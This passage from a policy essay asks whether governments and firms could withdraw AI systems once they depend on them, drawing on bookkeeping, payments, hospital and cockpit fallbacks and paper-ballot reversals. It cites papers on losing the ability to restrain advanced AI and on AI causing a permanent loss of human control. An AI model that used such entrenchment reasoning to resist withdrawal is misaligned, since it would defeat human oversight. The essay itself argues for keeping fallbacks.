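Expert opinion gives the forecasts only indirect support. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts, who rated 24 risks. Assuming organisations and governments took no further precautions, the experts on average gave competitive dynamics a 16.6 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. They also named finance among the three most vulnerable sectors. But the survey defined competitive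 dynamics as a race between AI developers or states, which is a different problem from accounting firms cutting back on reviews.

Even if all five premises are true, a high cost doesn't make withdrawal impossible. A government that weighed the costs would withdraw a system when

pH > W

Here p is the probability that keeping the system leads to disaster, H is the harm the disaster would do, and W is the cost of withdrawing the system. If W is $50 billion and H is $1 trillion, withdrawal makes sense when p is above 5 per cent. If dependence raises W to $200 billion, p has to be above 20 per cent.

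If five advisers put p at 2, 4, 8, 15 and 30 per cent, three of them favour withdrawal at the lower value of W. Only one does at the higher value, although their estimates of the danger are the same. The most plausible version of the argument is therefore that dependence raises the level of certainty a government needs before it acts, and governments are seldom very certain about new dangers. A fallback that lowers W would make it easier to agree on withdrawal.

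### The proposal to cut the electricity in 1931

According to Sabien's essay, when Thomas Edison died, the US government briefly considered cutting all electric power for two minutes as a tribute. Critics protested that this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, so President Herbert Hoover settled for a voluntary dimming of lights.

President Hoover's *Statement on a National Tribute to Thomas Alva Edison* (1931) confirms the main point of Sabien's version. Someone had suggested turning off the current at the generating plants, but Hoover found on inquiry that this would be "a great peril to life" because fire protection, water supply, sanitation, lifts and hospitals all needed electricity. He instead asked people to put out their own lights for one minute the following evening. Households across the country did so, according to American Heritage's *The Greatest Inventor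 Dies*. Hoover didn't mention two minutes, a public outcry or lost output, so his statement doesn't support those details.

Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. The country had managed without electric power until then, but within 49 years its president thought it too dangerous to switch the power off, even for a moment.

The episode is a weaker guide to what people would do in an emergency. The tribute had no practical benefit, so even a small risk to life was reason enough to refuse it, and Sabien accepts that honouring an inventor is a weaker motive than preventing a disaster. Americans also managed a partial shutdown, turning off their lamps while the pumps and hospitals kept running. Most bookkeeping could likewise stop safely for a short time, since nobody dies if an agent stops posting invoices for a day. Interrupting benefit payments or approvals for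 medical treatment could be more dangerous.

### Changing supplier or withdrawing in part

An office may be able to replace its AI supplier without giving up AI, because the market still has several strong competitors and AI makes old records easier to convert. But *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) identifies a newer kind of lock-in, to the tools that produce an organisation's software. Suppose an office has one company's agents write its payroll programs. It may own the programs and be able to run them anywhere, yet still need the same agents to update them when tax rates change, because its tests, instructions and staff training all suit those agents. The paper recommends keeping alternatives for the models and development tools as well as for the finished software.

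Another reply is that withdrawal could be partial. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, accepts that dependence will make restraint more costly. It suggests that governments could ideally restrict new AI while letting existing systems run. An agent that already reads invoices acceptably could then keep doing so. This weakens the argument considerably, because much of it assumes that stopping dangerous AI means removing useful AI. Sabien answers that the most powerful system will also be the most widely used, so the dangerous AI may already be running payroll. That would be less likely if offices used small, specialised models for routine work, as they could for much of their bookkeeping.

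Withdrawal could also be gradual. The firm with 20,000 invoices a month needs 11 more clerks to do without its agent. One clerk can process 1,600 invoices a month by hand, so if the firm hires one clerk a month and moves that many invoices from the agent each time, it can finish in 11 months without a backlog. Each new clerk adds about $4,500 a month to its costs, so it can limit the increase by stopping halfway if it decides the agent is safe for the smaller invoices.

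This plan works for one firm but perhaps not for a whole economy. If 100,000 American firms of this size did the same, they would need 1.1 million new clerks. The United States has only about 1.5 million bookkeeping clerks, and most already have jobs. A country would have to spread the change over many years or accept a lower volume of work.

A gradual return also depends on who still has the skill. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) models people who choose between working with AI and working without it. They lose nothing at first by using AI, but to go back they must relearn the skill, which takes longer the more time they have spent using AI. A population of experts adopts AI when working with it benefits them more than expert work does. The population can go back only if people relearn enough of the skill while working without AI, so a small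 fall in AI's advantage may not reverse the change.

In the model, two populations with the same level of AI use and the same average skill can end up in opposite states. Suppose two offices each have ten bookkeepers, of whom five use AI and five are experts. In the first office, the experts work without AI and do well, so their colleagues can see that going back is worthwhile. In the second, the experts use AI, and the people working by hand are novices who struggle and soon want AI too. If the model is right, an average skill score could mislead a manager, who should instead check the skill of the people who don't use AI and of those who only recently started. Like other models of skill loss, it still needs testing in real workplaces.

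### Whether people would adapt

People might also notice that they are losing control and resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises scenarios of gradual loss of control, such as the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for including only feedback that makes things worse. He points out that people interpret events, form movements and fight over new technology, so a trend can stop or reverse. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

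This is a fair criticism of any forecast in which a society drifts into disaster without resistance. But resistance can fail or come too late, and Jedlička himself lists lock-in among the forces that will shape the outcome.

Some evidence suggests that people dislike irreversible delegation when they know about it. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, gave people in Britain descriptions of tax, welfare and bail decisions made with or without AI. When a description emphasised efficiency, trust in government rose but people felt they had less control. When it emphasised problems such as dependence that would be hard to reverse, both trust and the sense of control fell sharply. The experiment measured reactions to short texts, so it does not show whether people would give up a faster tax refund to avoid such dependence. Wuttke and colleagues also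 warn of "failure by success", in which early savings hide the loss of control until it is hard to undo.

Some companies have already reversed decisions about AI. The payments company Klarna announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service staff, then began recruiting people again in 2025 after its chief executive acknowledged that cost-cutting had lowered quality. In August 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia cancelled 45 redundancies it had attributed to a new voice bot, after the staff's union challenged them. Both companies kept using AI. Customers or staff had complained within months, and the companies could still find people who knew the work. A firm has less opportunity to correct itself when a classification error in its accounts goes unnoticed for three years.

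### Fallbacks and exit plans

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) analyse how AI could lead to human extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a permanent loss of human control. They write that an organisation may keep the legal right to switch off a system but find it impractical to do so. Even so, they call this outcome "not inevitable" if the organisation has independent fallbacks, people who still understand the work, and tested procedures for changing over.

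Sienicki and Sienicki warn that stopping one program may not stop the process it belongs to. For example, a firm that switches off a faulty agent still has to find the payments it approved and the reports that other software built from its entries. They also warn that a fallback is useful only if the original failure doesn't disable it too. Their analysis is theoretical, so evidence on whether fallbacks work has to come from organisations that already keep them.

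Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial firms such as banks and insurers to have a documented and sufficiently tested exit plan for any computing service they buy for a critical or important function. The plan must identify alternatives and explain how the firm would move its data and work to another supplier or bring them in-house. The contract must also provide for a transition period in which the old supplier keeps the service running. These rules would apply to an AI agent that a bank bought to reconcile customers' accounts.

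An exit plan mainly covers an orderly departure. The transition period is of little use if the supplier goes bankrupt or a government bans its model overnight. DORA also requires firms to have continuity plans for sudden failures and to test them at least once a year. But it doesn't require anyone to be able to do the work without AI, so a bank could comply by switching to another AI supplier.

A firm can keep a second supplier ready cheaply. If the firm with 20,000 invoices sent one in 20 of them through another company's agent at twice the usual price, it would pay only $200 a month extra and would regularly learn whether the second agent worked. Having people process every invoice would cost an extra $46,400 a month. Most firms will therefore choose another AI as their fallback, and may remain unprepared for a problem that affects both systems.

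### Cash and offline payments in Sweden and Norway

Cash in Sweden shows what can happen to a fallback that people rarely use. In surveys by the central bank, the Riksbank, about four in ten people had paid in cash for their latest shop purchase in 2010, but about one in ten had by the early 2020s. Cash has large fixed costs, such as vans, machines and branches. If these came to 1 billion kronor a year, they would add 2 kronor to each payment if there were 500 million payments, but 10 kronor if there were 100 million. As the cost per payment rises, banks and shops have more reason to stop handling cash, which makes it less useful to everyone else.

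Sweden and Norway passed laws to counter this. Since 2021, Sweden's largest banks have had to provide enough places to withdraw cash that no more than 0.3 per cent of the population lives over 25 kilometres from one, but the law didn't require shops to accept cash. Norway strengthened customers' right to pay in cash in October 2024, and staffed shops there generally have to accept it.

Both countries also want cards to work when the network is down. A shop's terminal can check the card's chip and the customer's code, store the payment, and send it to the bank later. If the customer's account doesn't have enough money by then, somebody has to bear the loss. Norway's domestic card system, BankAxept, has a backup mode of this kind. In Sweden, the Riksbank and the payments industry set a target of July 2026 for people to be able to buy food, medicine and fuel by card offline.

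Cash doesn't always work as a fallback. In July 2021, the supermarket chain Coop closed most of its roughly 800 Swedish shops because an attack on a software supplier had disabled its tills, so customers couldn't buy food there even with banknotes. The fallback depended on the same tills as the main system, which is the problem Sienicki and Sienicki warn about. An office with an AI agent would have the same problem if its manual for doing the payroll by hand were stored where only the agent could retrieve it.

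### Practice in hospitals and cockpits

Hospitals with electronic records usually keep paper forms for when the computers are down. Many also have a few computers that regularly save a copy of current patients' records, which staff can read and print if the main system fails. An accounts office could similarly save its ledger and unpaid bills to an ordinary spreadsheet every night.

Hospitals need more than paper forms to keep working when their computers fail. Larsen and colleagues (2018) studied 76 safety reports from American hospitals that involved record system outages. In almost half, staff hadn't followed the backup procedure or didn't have one. This probably overstates how often the procedures fail, because staff file such reports when something has gone wrong. Long outages can also disrupt hospitals that do have a procedure. After a cyberattack in October 2020, the University of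 Vermont's hospitals went about four weeks without their electronic records and lost more than $50 million. Some younger doctors and nurses had to learn to keep paper charts.

Airlines train for the loss of automation more systematically. Since 2019, American rules have required airline pilots to practise flying departures and arrivals by hand in a simulator. Regulators have also encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights in suitable conditions, which costs very little.

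Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with less and less automation to see which skills they had forgotten. The pilots still controlled the aircraft and read its instruments fairly well, even if they had practised little. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next, and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots who followed the flight closely while the automation was on retained these thinking skills better. The study was small, but it suggests that an office drill in which staff type 50 invoices into a ledger would exercise the part of the job they are least likely to forget. They would learn more from working through a folder of contracts and unexplained differences in the accounts.

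Park and colleagues also recommend "fire drills", although in their simulation even doing a fifth of the work without AI only slowed the loss of skill. An office can't expect a yearly drill to keep everyone expert, but it can use one to find out that a password is missing or that the only person who understood the pension deductions has left.

### Countries that went back to paper ballots

Several countries have removed machines from a large administrative task. In 2006, nearly all Dutch voters used voting computers. That October, a campaign group showed on television that someone with brief access to a common model could replace its chips and change the results. The group also found that a radio receiver could pick up signals that might reveal a person's vote. An official commission recommended paper ballots in 2007, and the government abandoned the machines in 2008. Dutch voters have marked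 ballots with a red pencil since 2009.

About two million Germans voted on similar machines in the 2005 federal election. The Constitutional Court ruled in March 2009 that this had been unlawful, because ordinary citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election without technical knowledge. The whole country voted on paper that September. Ireland spent more than €50 million on machines, tried them in three constituencies in 2002, and sold them for scrap in 2012 for about €70,000. The money already spent didn't prevent any of these decisions, although Ireland paid to store its unused machines for years.

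In September 2017, two months before it elected a governor, Virginia withdrew approval for its remaining touch-screen voting machines. The affected areas switched to paper ballots counted by scanners. Machines still did the counting, but people could now check the results against the ballots, which they couldn't do with the touch-screen machines.

Brazil and India still vote electronically, so evidence of a weakness in voting machines doesn't always lead to a return to paper ballots. In the places that did return, the old method was simple and most officials had used it recently. Most of Germany had never stopped using it. Elections are also rare, and the number of voters limits how much there is to count. In the Dutch election of 2017, about 9,000 polling stations received roughly 1,200 ballots each, which a few people can count in an evening. A minister, a court or a state board could also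 decide for everyone, and the main drawback for voters was that results came later.

### Whether accounts and payments meet the same conditions

Bookkeeping meets some of these conditions, and payments meet few.

| Condition | Paper voting | Bookkeeping in one firm | A country's payments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time available | Weeks or months to prepare | Days for most entries, less for payroll | Seconds in a shop |
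| Volume without the machine | Limited by the number of voters | Manageable in a small firm, often not in a large one | Far too large for clerks |
| Old method still in use | Yes | Yes, in firms without AI | Cash, but less each year |
| Who can decide | One authority | The firm's managers, within the law | Many banks, shops and governments |
| Main loss | A later result | Higher costs and slower accounts | People can't buy or sell |

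Dutch shops take more than five billion card payments a year. That is over 13 million on an average day, more than the number of votes cast in the 2017 election. A country would struggle to recruit enough clerks to post these by hand every day.

But withdrawing AI from payments wouldn't require that. Banks cleared card payments with ordinary software long before they had AI agents, so they could go back to that software, just as Virginia could give up its touch screens and keep its scanners. A bank that uses AI to investigate suspicious payments could return to fixed rules and human investigators, with more delays and probably more fraud. It would lose this option if it dismissed the investigators and let AI rewrite the old software until nobody understood it.

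A single firm could more easily withdraw AI from its accounts. Its managers can decide alone, most entries can wait a few days, and bookkeepers who work without AI are still easy to find. Withdrawal would be harder for an accounting practice that has used agents to take on ten times as many clients, because it would have to give up most of those clients or hire many more people. It could stay able to work without AI by growing more slowly, but competitors that ignored the danger would grow faster.

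Rules that made every firm pay for a fallback could remove the competitive disadvantage of keeping one. A regulator could start with work that can't wait, such as wages, benefits and payments for medicines, and require a yearly test in which the usual AI system is unavailable. The rule for supplier invoices and management reports could be much looser.

A fallback for payroll can be fairly simple. When a cyberattack disabled the payroll company Kronos in December 2021, many employers repeated an earlier pay period and corrected the amounts later. Staff with fixed salaries usually got the right amount, but those who had worked overtime could be underpaid, sometimes for weeks, and some sued. An employer can prepare for such an outage by keeping its own daily record of hours and agreeing with its bank in advance how to resend the last payment file.
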